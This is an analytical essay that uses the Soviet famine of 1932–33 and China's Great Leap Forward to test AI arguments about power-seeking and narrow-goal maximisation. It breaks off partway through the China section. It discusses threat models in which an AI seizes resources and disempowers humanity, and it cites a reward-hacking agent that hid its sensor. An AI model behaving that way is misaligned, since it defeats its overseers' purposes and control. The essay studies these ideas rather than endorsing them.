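# Regimes That Drove Single Objectives to Catastrophic Extremes, and What They Suggest About AI

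## Why do these cases matter to arguments about AI?

Several governments of the twentieth century gave their officials a narrow target, such as a tonnage of grain or a number of arrests, and kept pressing for it while the pressure wrecked the farms, institutions and populations they depended on. Historians study these episodes as famine, political terror and genocide. They also bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence: will a capable agent with a narrow goal push that goal to a ruinous extreme? The main cases are these:

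- The Soviet famine of 1932–33 followed the state's seizure of grain from farms that it had just forced into collectives, and killed between about 5.5 and 8.7 million people.
- In the Great Terror of 1937–38 the Soviet police shot about 680,000 people by their own count, and estimates that add deaths in camps and prisons reach about 1.2 million.
- China's Great Leap Forward, a drive begun in 1958 to industrialise and multiply harvests within a few years, ended in a famine that killed between about 15 and 45 million people, with a few estimates higher still.
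- Nazi Germany (1933–45) murdered between 5 and 6 million Jews, along with millions of other civilians and prisoners of war.
- Democratic Kampuchea, the state that the Khmer Rouge ran in Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused between about 1.5 and 2 million deaths in a population of under 8 million.
- Tanzania moved at least 5 million rural people into planned villages, largely by compulsion between 1973 and 1976, with individual deaths but no mass mortality.

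The famine figures are excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected in normal years. Demographers estimate them from incomplete censuses and registers, and they disagree about how many deaths a normal year would have had, so the ranges are wide. Tanzania is on the list for comparison, because ambitious state planning failed there without mass killing.

### The dispute in steps

1. An AI system becomes capable enough to find effective means to almost any end.
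2. It has an objective that covers only part of what people care about.
3. Resources, control and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so the system goes after them.
4. Nothing in the objective tells the system to stop, so it carries on after the things left out have begun to suffer, and the result is a catastrophe.
5. The objection: people, companies and governments are capable and have goals too, and they do not behave like this. Capability plus a goal therefore cannot be enough to produce the catastrophe.
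6. The reply: a few governments did behave like this, or seem to have.

The first four steps are much older than today's AI systems. Stuart Russell gave the core of them in mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Suppose a system is choosing values for n variables, and its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. The system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and one of those variables may be something people need. The neglected variables don't count towards the objective, so the system scores higher by giving up all of one for even a slight gain. The standard illustration is an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes over the world's resources to make more of them.

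The argument also applies to an AI with many goals, if at least one of them can never be fully satisfied. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* A diver who runs short of oxygen fights for it but forgets about it once there is enough, whereas a wish to improve the world has no limit. Someone with both desires would still always want more. On this view, an AI system with a hundred goals, ninety-nine of them easy to satisfy, would use its remaining resources to pursue the hundredth.

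### Who makes the objection

The version about organisations goes back to Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Grace rewrote the argument for catastrophe with corporations in place of AI systems, and most of it still applied. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what people at large want, nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones, and a big firm can do far more than any individual. This reasoning implies that corporations will ruin the world. Grace granted that they cause real problems, but wrote that "we do not generally consider such issues existentially deadly".

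A defender of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people who restrain them, or that corporations lack the intelligence or consistency to do worse. Grace anticipated this and replied that, if those are the reasons, the argument about AI has to include them as premises and show that they apply to corporations but not to AI systems. This seems fair, and history can help by showing which conditions were present when an organisation did go to extremes.

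Grace also doubted that a system with goals has to maximise, meaning keep increasing one quantity regardless of the effect on anything else. Software could plan and forecast like someone who tries to make Walmart profitable without searching for every possible way to increase profit. She noted that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She concluded that existential risk from AI remained a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered that existing work already addressed her points, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoided them.

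The philosopher David Thorstad presented the strongest current form of the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separated three claims that step 3 combines. The first is that power would help an agent reach its goals, whatever they are. The second is that the agent will therefore pursue power. The third, which the catastrophe requires, is that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad accepted the first claim but denied that the other two follow, because "agents have multiple goals and are not always willing to pursue one goal" when that means sacrificing the rest. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

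Thorstad's reasoning and the diver example both start from the fact that agents want many things, but they lead to opposite conclusions because they differ in what the agent's other wants are about. Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbery because they concern the people it would hurt. Someone with many goals but no concern for those people would not be held back, and neither would a government with many ambitions but no concern for its peasants.

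Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, objects in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He finds them more mixed than that, but he keeps a weaker version of the worry. He argues that training produces many kinds of strange behaviour, some of which will be persistent and coherent and some destructive, and that a very capable system combining these traits would be dangerous even without one master goal.

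Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor trust institutions to correct AI systems that misbehave. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with an important decision. This is plausible where information about results reaches people who can change the policy. It is much less reassuring where the people who see the damage have no say or have reason to keep quiet.

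There is some, though thin, evidence that more intelligent organisations are less single-minded. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, AI models and human institutions. Others ranked the entities by intelligence or by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal would explain an entity's behaviour. The institutions rated more intelligent were also rated less coherent. But this was a pilot survey of opinion, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) has since measured the errors of AI models instead of surveying opinion. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested a possible exception, which is that people may make themselves more coherent when they form organisations around a mission. That description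 fits a revolutionary party better than it fits most corporations.

### Why governments are the harder test

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a short reply to Grace, argued that she had picked the wrong organisations. It said that anyone worried about the most powerful AI systems should look at the most powerful human organisations, and that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on huge numbers of people. The reply also argued that companies have no nuclear weapons partly because governments would never allow it. This considerably weakens the corporate evidence, since companies' good record may owe as much to restraint by governments as to their own nature.

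No government has ever ruled everybody or lasted forever, and the reply left open whether the record of governments supports the argument about AI or undermines it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) used a formal model of decision-making to examine how useful power is. He concluded that power's usefulness may be of limited help in predicting what an agent will do, but that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad's reluctant bank robber has no such chance, but a ruling party that has removed its rivals, the free press and the independent courts is much closer to absolute power, at least inside its own borders.

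Ordinary people may be a bad guide to other kinds of mind, as Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), on artificial superintelligence (ASI). Evolution gave humans social instincts, he says, and an algorithm that searches for the actions that best achieve its objective will be ruthless unless somebody works out how to make it otherwise. Those instincts would explain why most people never behave like the imaginary paperclip maker. But the regimes had human staff, most of whom presumably had the same instincts. If millions died anyway, something in the way these organisations worked overcame their members' restraint, and it would be useful to know what.

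These six cases can refute the claim that capable organisations made of people never pursue a target to the point of catastrophe, provided the regimes were capable organisations that did so. The cases can't show how often governments do this, because they were selected for being disasters, and most governments have never done anything comparable.

### Maximising, proxy targets and Goodhart's law

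In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Holden Karnofsky gave a general reason to expect trouble from maximising. He wrote as a funder of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Maximising X means putting everything else aside for X, which he called "a terrible idea unless you're really sure you have the right X". Effective altruists are not sure, because they cannot reliably define or measure the good, and they disagree about whether a larger future population would be better or worse.

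Karnofsky still thought that the movement mostly behaved well. He credited its members, who have the mixed values and moderation of other people, rather than its central idea. So he and Thorstad agree on what protects people from their own goals, but Karnofsky considered that protection fragile. He disliked circles in which people show off how little moderation they accept. He also argued that promoting a goal widely can harm the goal itself if it fills a movement with people who will lie or break promises to advance it.

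Large organisations also usually cannot measure what they want, so they use a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Once people are rewarded for raising a measure, it tends to stop tracking what it measured. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Take a clinic with 2,400 minutes of doctors' time a week. The owners want patients to get the right treatment, but they pay the doctors by the number of patients seen. Shorter appointments lead to more mistakes, at rates invented here for the example:

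| Minutes per patient | Patients seen | Share treated correctly | Patients treated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| 20 | 120 | 85% | 102 |
| 10 | 240 | 50% | 120 |
| 5 | 480 | 10% | 48 |

As appointments shrink from 30 minutes to 10, the number of patients seen (the target) and the number treated correctly (the purpose) both rise, so the owners have every reason to think they chose a good measure. When appointments shrink from 10 minutes to 5, the number seen doubles, but the number treated correctly drops from 120 to 48, which is lower than it was with 30-minute appointments. The owners' weekly figures show only the doubling. A doctor under enough pressure can raise the number seen further by entering the same patient twice, and the owners can then learn nothing about treatment from the count.

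Machines can do the equivalent. Thorstad cites a simulated agent that earned more reward the fewer dry tomato plants it saw. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

### Three tests for a counterexample

Thorstad claims that an agent's various aims hold one another in check. A regime counts against this claim only if it sacrificed other things it valued for the sake of one target. A government that wanted grain, factories, security and loyalty, and balanced them badly, would only show poor judgement. The best evidence comes from cases where officials had two orders, could not carry out both, and had to choose.

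*Did the regime keep pursuing the target after doing so began to defeat the target's purpose?* In the clinic example, this is the move from 10 minutes to 5. The question also separates a proxy that went wrong from an aim that was murderous from the start. Where a regime set out to kill a group of people, their deaths were the purpose, and Goodhart's law does not explain them.

A case is more relevant to AI if the organisation was capable of acting otherwise, because the argument about AI concerns systems that are good at finding means to their ends. A state with no stored food, no transport and no knowledge of what was happening in its villages would have failed through weakness. Evidence of capability includes reserves that the government could have released, exports that it could have stopped and reports that it could have read. Capability can also be uneven, since a state may be very good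 at searching barns and arresting people but very bad at growing food.

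## How did Soviet grain quotas lead to famine in 1932–33?

The ruling Communists, the Bolsheviks, planned to pay for rapid industrialisation out of farming, which still produced about 40 percent of national income in 1928. Grain fed the growing towns, earned money abroad and filled the state's reserves. The Soviet government obtained it through compulsory deliveries, known as procurement, and set a quota for how much each region had to deliver. The grain left in the countryside, known as retention, had to feed the villages and provide seed for the next crop.

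The Bolsheviks had seized grain before, in the Civil War of 1918–22. Peasants responded by planting less, and by 1921 the sown area was about 35 percent smaller than in 1916. About five million people died in the famine of 1921, and Lenin brought back a market in food. The Bolsheviks concluded that they needed more control over farming, according to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024). They could instead have concluded that people grow less grain when the state takes it.

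### From the plan to the famine

Planners set grain targets for each province in the First Five-Year Plan, published in 1928. If harvests had been as large as they expected, nobody would have had to starve. For 1932, they expected the average province to produce 1.80 kilograms of grain per person per day, deliver 0.32 and keep 1.47, almost twice the official guideline for what people needed. Actual harvests were far smaller. The average province kept only 0.92 kilograms that year, and the state took about 25 percent of the crop instead of the planned share of about 11 percent.

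Late in 1929 the government began forcing peasants to give up their family farms and join large collective ones. It paused in 1930 and then resumed. By the summer of 1932 more than 60 percent of rural households lived on collective farms, including almost 70 percent of those in Ukraine. The authorities exiled about two million people as kulaks, a label for richer peasants that officials also used for those who resisted. Many of the exiles had been among the better farmers. Other peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, or neglected them once the collective owned them. Between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses fell by 42 percent and the number of cattle by 40 percent. With fewer horses to pull ploughs and less manure to fertilise the fields, poor harvests became more likely. Families had also usually eaten their animals in bad years, so villages lost that protection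 against a poor harvest.

Markevich and colleagues' reconstructed figures for Ukraine show what happened next. The percentages are calculated from the two columns before them.

| Harvest year | Production (million tons) | Procurement (million tons) | Share taken | Retention (kg per rural person per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 14.9 | 2.0 | 13% | 1.44 |
| 1929 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 28% | 1.48 |
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% | 1.69 |
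| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% | 1.04 |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% | 0.54 |
| 1933 | 16.3 | 6.1 | 37% | 1.12 |

The harvest of 1931 was more than a quarter smaller than that of 1930, but the state took almost as much grain as before. News of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not reduce procurement. Peasants left with too little to eat ate the seed they had saved for sowing, which helped make the next harvest even smaller.

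Stalin lowered the original quotas for 1932, but he told officials to collect as much as they could. He sent two of his closest deputies, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, to get the rest of the grain from Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Brigades of officials and activists searched homes and farmyards for hidden stocks. A law of 7 August 1932 made stealing collective-farm property punishable by death, or by ten years' imprisonment if there were mitigating circumstances. The law covered grain in the fields, so hungry people who cut a few ears of wheat risked execution.

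Officials also blacklisted villages that missed their quotas. In those villages they seized other food as well as grain, blocked deliveries of food and manufactured goods, arrested local officials and deported peasants. A village short of grain could therefore lose the rest of its food too. On 14 December the Politburo, the party's top committee, accused Ukrainian nationalists inside the party and the local bureaucracy of sabotaging procurement, and ordered regional authorities to crush resistance and fill the quotas.

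In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving in search of food. Deaths peaked in the first half of that year. Ukraine had received 176,200 tons of aid in 1932, or about 15 grams per person per day for its 32 million people.

The pressure eventually reduced the amount of grain the state received. In 1932 the state took a larger share of Ukraine's crop than in 1930, but got only 4.2 million tons instead of 7.7 million. Unlike the clinic whose doctors see more patients but cure fewer, the state got less even of what it measured. But procurement from Ukraine rose again in 1933, and the government sent extra tractors to the worst-hit regions. Grain production there had recovered by 1936, though the rural population still had not by 1939. If the leaders cared much more about grain and control than about peasants' lives, they may not have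 regarded the policy as a failure.

### Rebuilding the harvest figures

Historians have long disagreed about whether the 1932 harvest was simply too small. Official statistics can't settle the question because the government exaggerated harvests to make its policies look successful. Markevich and colleagues reconstructed the harvest figures in two ways.

The first method estimates the 1932 harvest from a secret report by Gosplan, the state planning agency, that only the most senior officials saw. The report gave the share of each province's harvest that the government collected. The government had physically counted this grain, so dividing the amount by the share gives the harvest. For example, if the government collected 4.2 million tons from Ukraine and that was 46 percent of the crop, the whole crop was about 9.1 million tons. This works only if Gosplan's shares were right. If peasants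 hid unusually large amounts of grain in 1932, the true harvest was bigger than this estimate.

The second method did not use Soviet harvest reports. The researchers estimated how weather and geography had affected grain production between 1901 and 1915, then used that relationship to predict later harvests. This gave figures for many more years, but they may be misleading if Soviet policies changed how much grain a field could produce in given weather.

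They then asked whether Ukraine could have fed itself in 1932, using the first set of figures:

1. Ukraine produced 9.1 million tons, and the state took 4.2 million.
2. That left 4.9 million tons for 24.8 million rural people, or about 0.54 kilograms each per day.
3. By official guidelines they needed about 0.78 kilograms, so they were about 30 percent short. In the famine of 1921–22, regions had starved when retention fell below 0.63.
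4. With no procurement at all, rural people would have had 1.01 kilograms each.
5. Sharing the crop among everyone in Ukraine, including the towns, would have given each person 0.79 kilograms.

The other Soviet republics had about one kilogram per person from their own harvests, so they did not need Ukrainian grain to avoid famine.

The result in step 5 is only just above the requirement, and losses in storage and transport, which one Soviet statistician put at about 5 percent, would push it below. The figures also count seed as food. But the guidelines describe how much food people need to do farm work, which is more than they need to stay alive, and the calculation leaves out potatoes, milk and other foods. The harvest would have had to be about a fifth smaller than the estimate to bring the average for the whole of Ukraine down to the 1921–22 famine level.

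The previous year provides a check on step 4. Retention after the 1931 harvest was 1.04 kilograms, close to what rural people would have had in 1932 without procurement. Ukraine's death rate then rose from its usual 18 per 1,000 to about 22. In 1933, after retention had halved, it reached about 60. Ending procurement from rural Ukraine would therefore have prevented most famine deaths, though probably not all, since some villages could have had almost nothing even when the average was higher.

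### Did deaths follow the harvest or the population?

The economist Natalya Naumenko points out in *Stalin's Famine* that Ukraine had about a fifth of the Soviet population but at least 40 percent of the famine deaths. This does not necessarily mean that the government singled out Ukrainians, since they were the largest ethnic group in the main grain regions, where the state had the most grain to collect and a failed harvest would do the most harm.

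To separate these explanations, Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus between 1922 and 1940. No records give famine deaths by ethnicity, so they tested whether deaths rose more in provinces where more of the rural population had been Ukrainian in the 1926 census. In simplified form, their equation is:

*death rate in the following year = β × (Ukrainian share × famine year) + γ × (grain per person × famine year) + other factors*

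"Famine year" is 1 for 1932 and 0 for every other year. The other factors include how urban each province was, lasting differences between provinces, and changes that affected every province in the same year. If Ukrainians died at higher rates in the famine, β should be positive. If small harvests caused the deaths, γ should be negative, because provinces with less grain would have lost more people.

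They found a β of 0.051, which means that an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than an equally urban province with the same predicted harvest but no Ukrainians. The normal death rate in the sample was only 21 per 1,000. The estimate of γ was close to zero, so provinces with poorer harvests did not lose more people once the researchers accounted for the Ukrainian share. Using the harvest figures from the Gosplan report gave almost the same β.

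Because the comparison covered only nineteen provinces, with all of Ukraine counted as one, the researchers repeated it with about 1,600 districts in Ukraine and Russia. They had death rates for these districts in 1928 and 1933 but no harvest or procurement figures. Within the same province, districts with more Ukrainians again had higher famine mortality, and this was also true in Russia alone. Other ethnic minorities in the sample did not show the same pattern. Ukrainian areas had not suffered unusually in the famine of 1892, under the tsars, so it is unlikely that something long-standing about Ukrainian villages made them more vulnerable.

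Death rates were also 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower just across the border in Russia than in Ukraine. Markevich and colleagues think the ban on leaving Ukraine contributed to this gap, as survivors' accounts suggest. But the gap disappears once they adjust for the share of Ukrainians in each district, so the border comparison cannot show how many deaths the ban caused.

The researchers then estimated how many people would have died if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else. Their model gives about 2.26 million excess deaths across the three republics. With equal death rates, it gives 0.51 million, or 77 percent fewer. For Ukraine alone, excess deaths fall by 92 percent, from 1.51 million to 0.12 million. The model's totals are well below demographers' estimates, partly because registrars missed many deaths during the famine.

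These percentages measure the extra mortality associated with being Ukrainian, and they are accurate only if the comparison accounted for everything else that mattered. They don't measure how many people procurement killed, because Russians and Belarusians also had to deliver grain, and some of them starved as a result. Those deaths remain in the hypothetical case where β is zero.

In 1932 the state took a share of the harvest about 18 percentage points higher from an entirely Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. To isolate the effect of this difference, the researchers estimated deaths in each province twice, first with the grain it actually kept and then with the grain it would have kept without the difference. The difference accounts for 57 percent of excess deaths in Ukraine and 33 percent in the whole sample, roughly half of the total effect they attribute to anti-Ukrainian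 bias. Seizures of other food, restrictions on movement and the distribution of aid may explain some of the rest.

### How much did collectivisation matter?

In an earlier study of districts within Ukraine, *The Political Economy of Famine*, Naumenko (2021) found that collectivisation explained up to 52 percent of excess deaths, and weather up to 8.1 percent. The weather in 1931 and 1932 should have produced harvests close to the 1924–29 average. Districts that lacked government-favoured industries also suffered more, and she found some evidence of discrimination against ethnic Ukrainians and Germans.

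The 52 percent for collectivisation cannot be added to the 92 percent for anti-Ukrainian bias, because the two studies divide up the same deaths in different ways. Their causes also overlap, since collectivisation had gone further in areas with many Ukrainians. According to the later paper, the earlier one could not separate famine deaths from normal mortality and had no figures for production or procurement. I am therefore cautious about the exact 52 percent, though it fits with collectivisation's effects on livestock and experienced farmers.

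The historian Mark Tauger disputes much of this. In *The Environmental Economy of the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933* (2023), he accused Naumenko of misrepresenting evidence and leaving out the natural disasters of 1931–32. Naumenko (2023), in *Response to Professor Tauger's Comments*, admitted that her historical background contained oversimplifications but stood by her results. Tauger (2024), in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, then set out his reasons for blaming the environment:

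- Plant disease and pests destroyed much of the crop. One archival report described rust, a fungal disease of grain, across almost the whole of Ukraine.
- Weather that is good for grain can also be good for fungi, so a formula based on temperature and rainfall may predict a good harvest in a year of severe disease.
- Moscow sharply reduced procurement from Ukraine in 1932, and intended some of the grain it collected in early 1933 for seed.
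- Collective farms produced much more grain in 1933. If collectivisation had caused the famine, Tauger argues, more famines should have followed as it spread.

His point about disease is a good objection to the weather-based predictions, including Naumenko's estimate that weather explained at most 8.1 percent of deaths. It weakens the calculation of Ukraine's food supply much less, because that calculation already uses a harvest less than half the size of 1930's, whatever the cause. Disease can't explain why the state removed 46 percent of that harvest. An infestation that affected all of Ukraine also wouldn't explain why, within the same province, more people died in districts where Ukrainians made up a larger share of the population.

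Tauger is right that Moscow reduced procurement, as the table shows. But the harvest fell even faster, so the smaller quota still took a larger share of it. The better harvest of 1933 shows that collective farming did not cause famine every year. In 1932 it was combined with a disrupted countryside, two poor harvests and officials determined to collect whatever they could find.

### Was the famine intended?

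Ukraine regards the famine, which Ukrainians call the Holodomor, as genocide. Historians including Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum argue that the Soviet government deliberately used hunger against Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft disagree. They found that Soviet grain production fell in 1932 and argue that Ukraine suffered most because it was a major farming region hit by bad weather, not because of any policy against Ukrainians as such. Viktor Kondrashin points out that the famine was just as severe in some parts of Russia.

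Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine. Historians have found many other secret Soviet orders, so the absence of this one is evidence against a long-prepared plan, although leaders do not always write down their reasons. The documents show that Stalin saw the shortage as a political conflict. In August 1932 he wrote to Kaganovich that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the quotas, and that the government "could lose Ukraine". In May 1933, with the famine near its worst, he told the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the Soviet state.

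The death rates show who was most likely to die, but they can't show what Stalin was thinking. They are compatible with Kondrashin's evidence, because huge numbers could have starved in some Russian districts even if Ukrainians were more likely to die on average. They are harder to reconcile with Davies and Wheatcroft's explanation. If Ukrainians had died mainly because they lived in grain regions with failed harvests, the link between ethnicity and death rates should have largely disappeared when the researchers compared provinces with similar harvests.

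Markevich and colleagues also looked for signs of bias before the famine. They found that the 1928 plan left an entirely Ukrainian province with 0.275 kilograms less grain per person per day than a province with the same production target and no Ukrainians, a gap of about a third of the official food requirement. But the planners expected such large harvests that even Ukrainian provinces would have had enough to eat. The targets are therefore evidence of unequal treatment, but not of a plan to kill.

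Soviet leaders may have wanted Ukrainian deaths from the start, but only if they secretly expected the disastrous harvest of 1932. They may have meant to leave Ukrainians with less food than others but enough to live on, and then decided to keep collecting grain after the harvest failed. Or they may have known their production targets were too optimistic without realising how badly the harvest would fall short. Markevich and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, but hold the regime responsible for the deaths in every case.

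I find the second and third possibilities more convincing than the first. They explain why the original targets left enough food, why the government later lowered the quotas, and why enforcement that winter was so harsh. They also make it hard to blame the famine on a grain target alone. According to secret police reports, Ukrainian peasants had resisted collectivisation more strongly than others, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on deaths. The link between ethnicity and mortality was strongest in the areas that mattered most for grain. The government probably wanted both the grain and obedience from the people who grew it, and taking their food served both aims.

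### The famine in Kazakhstan

Between 1 and 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan, most of them ethnic Kazakhs. The 1926 census had counted only about 4 million Kazakhs in the Soviet Union, so Kazakhs lost a much larger share of their population than Ukrainians did. Many Kazakhs were nomadic herders. The state took their animals and grain and forced them to settle, which destroyed their main source of food.

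Markevich and colleagues left Kazakhstan out because it has no reliable mortality figures for these years, so their finding that other minorities did not die at unusually high rates applies only to Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Fear of Ukrainian nationalism may help explain why Ukrainians died at higher rates than their neighbours, but it cannot explain what happened to the Kazakhs. In both famines, the government took people's food and destroyed their way of producing more.

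## How did China's grain targets lead to famine in 1959–61?

In 1957 Mao Zedong, China's Communist leader since 1949, warned party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking so much grain that peasants turned against the government (Meng, Qian and Yared, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, 2015). Less than three years later, Mao's government was collecting grain from starving villages.

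China had copied much of the Soviet system. From 1953 the state was the only legal buyer of grain, and by the late 1950s it had brought almost all peasants into collective farms. It banned private grain markets and stopped peasants from moving away, so each village depended on the grain left after the state took its share. In the mid-1950s the state usually took nearly 30 percent of the crop and sold some of it back to villages that ran short.

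### From Mao's pledge to the communes

In November 1957 Mao declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had just promised to overtake the United States in the same time. Two of Mao's senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, had argued for slower growth. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao attacked both men at party conferences in 1958 until they confessed their mistakes in front of their colleagues. The cautious leader of Henan province lost his post, while Mao promoted an enthusiastic supporter, Ke Qingshi, to the Politburo. Other officials could see that optimistic forecasts were safer than cautious ones.

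During the Great Leap Forward, the government gave provinces, counties and townships growth targets and encouraged them to compete. From 1958 it also assigned most counties a target for grain yield, the amount grown on a given area of land, based on their location. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2022) judge that all of these yield targets were unrealistically high.

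In the same year the party merged collective farms into much larger people's communes. Members ate in communal kitchens and no longer earned more by working harder. Survivors remember kitchens that served large meals and then suddenly ran out of food. Officials also enforced new farming methods that damaged the crops.

Meanwhile, about 41 million people, or 21 percent of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. About 17 million went to work in rural iron, steel and other heavy industry, and 16 million moved to the cities. The area sown with grain shrank from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958 and 116 million in 1959. Mao wanted part of this reduction. He believed reports of enormous harvests and expected China would soon have more grain than it could use, so he proposed resting some of the land.

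Industry and farming were therefore competing for the same workers, but the grain figures hid the conflict. Leaders who believed those figures could think they were getting more steel and more food at once. In fact, the harvest fell by 15 percent in 1959 and by over 15 percent in 1960.

### The contest to report record yields

In June 1958 a commune in Henan announced a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tons per hectare. Other places quickly claimed higher yields. People called these announcements "sputniks", after the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the year before.

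| Date in 1958 | Province | Crop | Claimed yield (jin per mu) | Tons per hectare (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Henan | Wheat | 2,015 | 15 |
| 18 June | Hubei | Wheat | 4,353 | 33 |
| 30 June | Hebei | Wheat | 5,103 | 38 |
| 22 September | Qinghai | Wheat | 8,585 | 64 |
| 12 July | Fujian | Rice | 3,275 | 25 |
| 5 September | Guangdong | Rice | 60,437 | 450 |

China actually harvested about 200 million tons that year from 128 million hectares, or about 1.6 tons per hectare. The Guangdong claim was almost 300 times that yield.

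The record yields came from particular fields and communes, but provinces exaggerated their total harvests as well. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with figures that the government corrected later. All 22 had reported too much. These are eight of them:

| Province | Reported harvest (million tons) | Corrected harvest (million tons) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
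| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Yunnan | 17.0 | 5.4 | 215% |
| Guangdong | 30.0 | 10.3 | 192% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154% |
| Jiangsu | 22.5 | 11.1 | 103% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Guizhou | 9.0 | 5.3 | 71% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

Anhui, Jiangsu, Hebei and Hubei each reported a harvest of 22.5 million tons, although each had really grown between 8.4 and 11.1 million. Four identical figures are very unlikely to have come from weighing the grain.

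Leaders in Beijing knew that local officials exaggerated harvests, but they underestimated by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons, even after allowing for false reporting. He guaranteed at least 375 million, nearly twice the true figure.

Ambition explains some of the lying, and fear probably explains more of it. In 1957 Mao had invited criticism of the party and then punished the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies. Criticising grain procurement was one of the main ways to become a "rightist". He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, tested whether the purge changed how the surviving officials behaved. They counted its victims in about 1,400 counties and compared what happened there during the Great Leap Forward:

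- In a county with 226 victims, officials were 11 percentage points more likely to leave people with under 165 kilograms of grain a year than in a county with 55. That was roughly a subsistence ration.
- The same difference in victims raised the predicted death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand.
- Heavily purged counties were also more likely to announce record yields in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. He and Wu found 1,888 such figures from 865 counties.

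Two earlier campaigns of repression, not directly connected with grain policy, did not have these effects. That makes it less likely that the purged counties simply had harsher officials all along. The effect on deaths looks small, but the study can only detect differences between counties. If the purge also frightened officials in counties with few victims, its total effect was larger.

### How false reports became real deliveries

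False reports became much more dangerous in 1958, when the government began to base grain quotas on the estimated harvest for the coming year. Since 1955, it had fixed each area's quota for three years based on normal yields, and peasants did not have to deliver more after a good harvest. Under the new system, officials who promised unrealistically large harvests had to deliver more grain.

Suppose a county harvests 100 tons but reports 200, and the state takes 30 percent of the reported figure. The state collects 60 tons and the county keeps 40, instead of the 70 it would have kept with an honest report. According to the state's records, the county still has 140 tons, so nobody should be hungry.

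The rules could be even harsher. The government, according to He and Wu, told officials to collect 80 to 90 percent of the surplus, the grain left after villages had met their own needs. The last column below applies an 85 percent rate to a county that needs 60 tons for food and seed.

| Reported harvest (true harvest: 100 tons) | Left if the state takes 30% of the reported harvest | Left if the state takes 85% of the reported surplus |
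|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 66 |
| 120 | 64 | 49 |
| 150 | 55 | 23.5 |
| 200 | 40 | Nothing (quota of 119) |

Under the surplus rule, exaggerating the harvest by just 20 percent leaves the county with too little.

Procurement rose less than these sums imply, because officials could not collect grain that did not exist. Thirty percent of Shandong's reported harvest would have been 15 million tons, more than the whole province grew. But between 1957 and 1959 the state's grain procurement rose by 40 percent while output fell by 13 percent, so the state's share of the crop grew by about 60 percent, compared with a doubling in the simple example.

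When deliveries fell short, officials accused peasants of hiding grain. The accusation was believable because village leaders had often underreported harvests in earlier years to keep more grain for themselves or their neighbours. Officials ransacked homes, interrogated heads of households and withheld rations. Officials who had boasted of record harvests could not easily call off the search without admitting they had lied. Criticising the policy was dangerous even for senior leaders, and the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, lost his post after doing so at a party meeting in Lushan in 1959.

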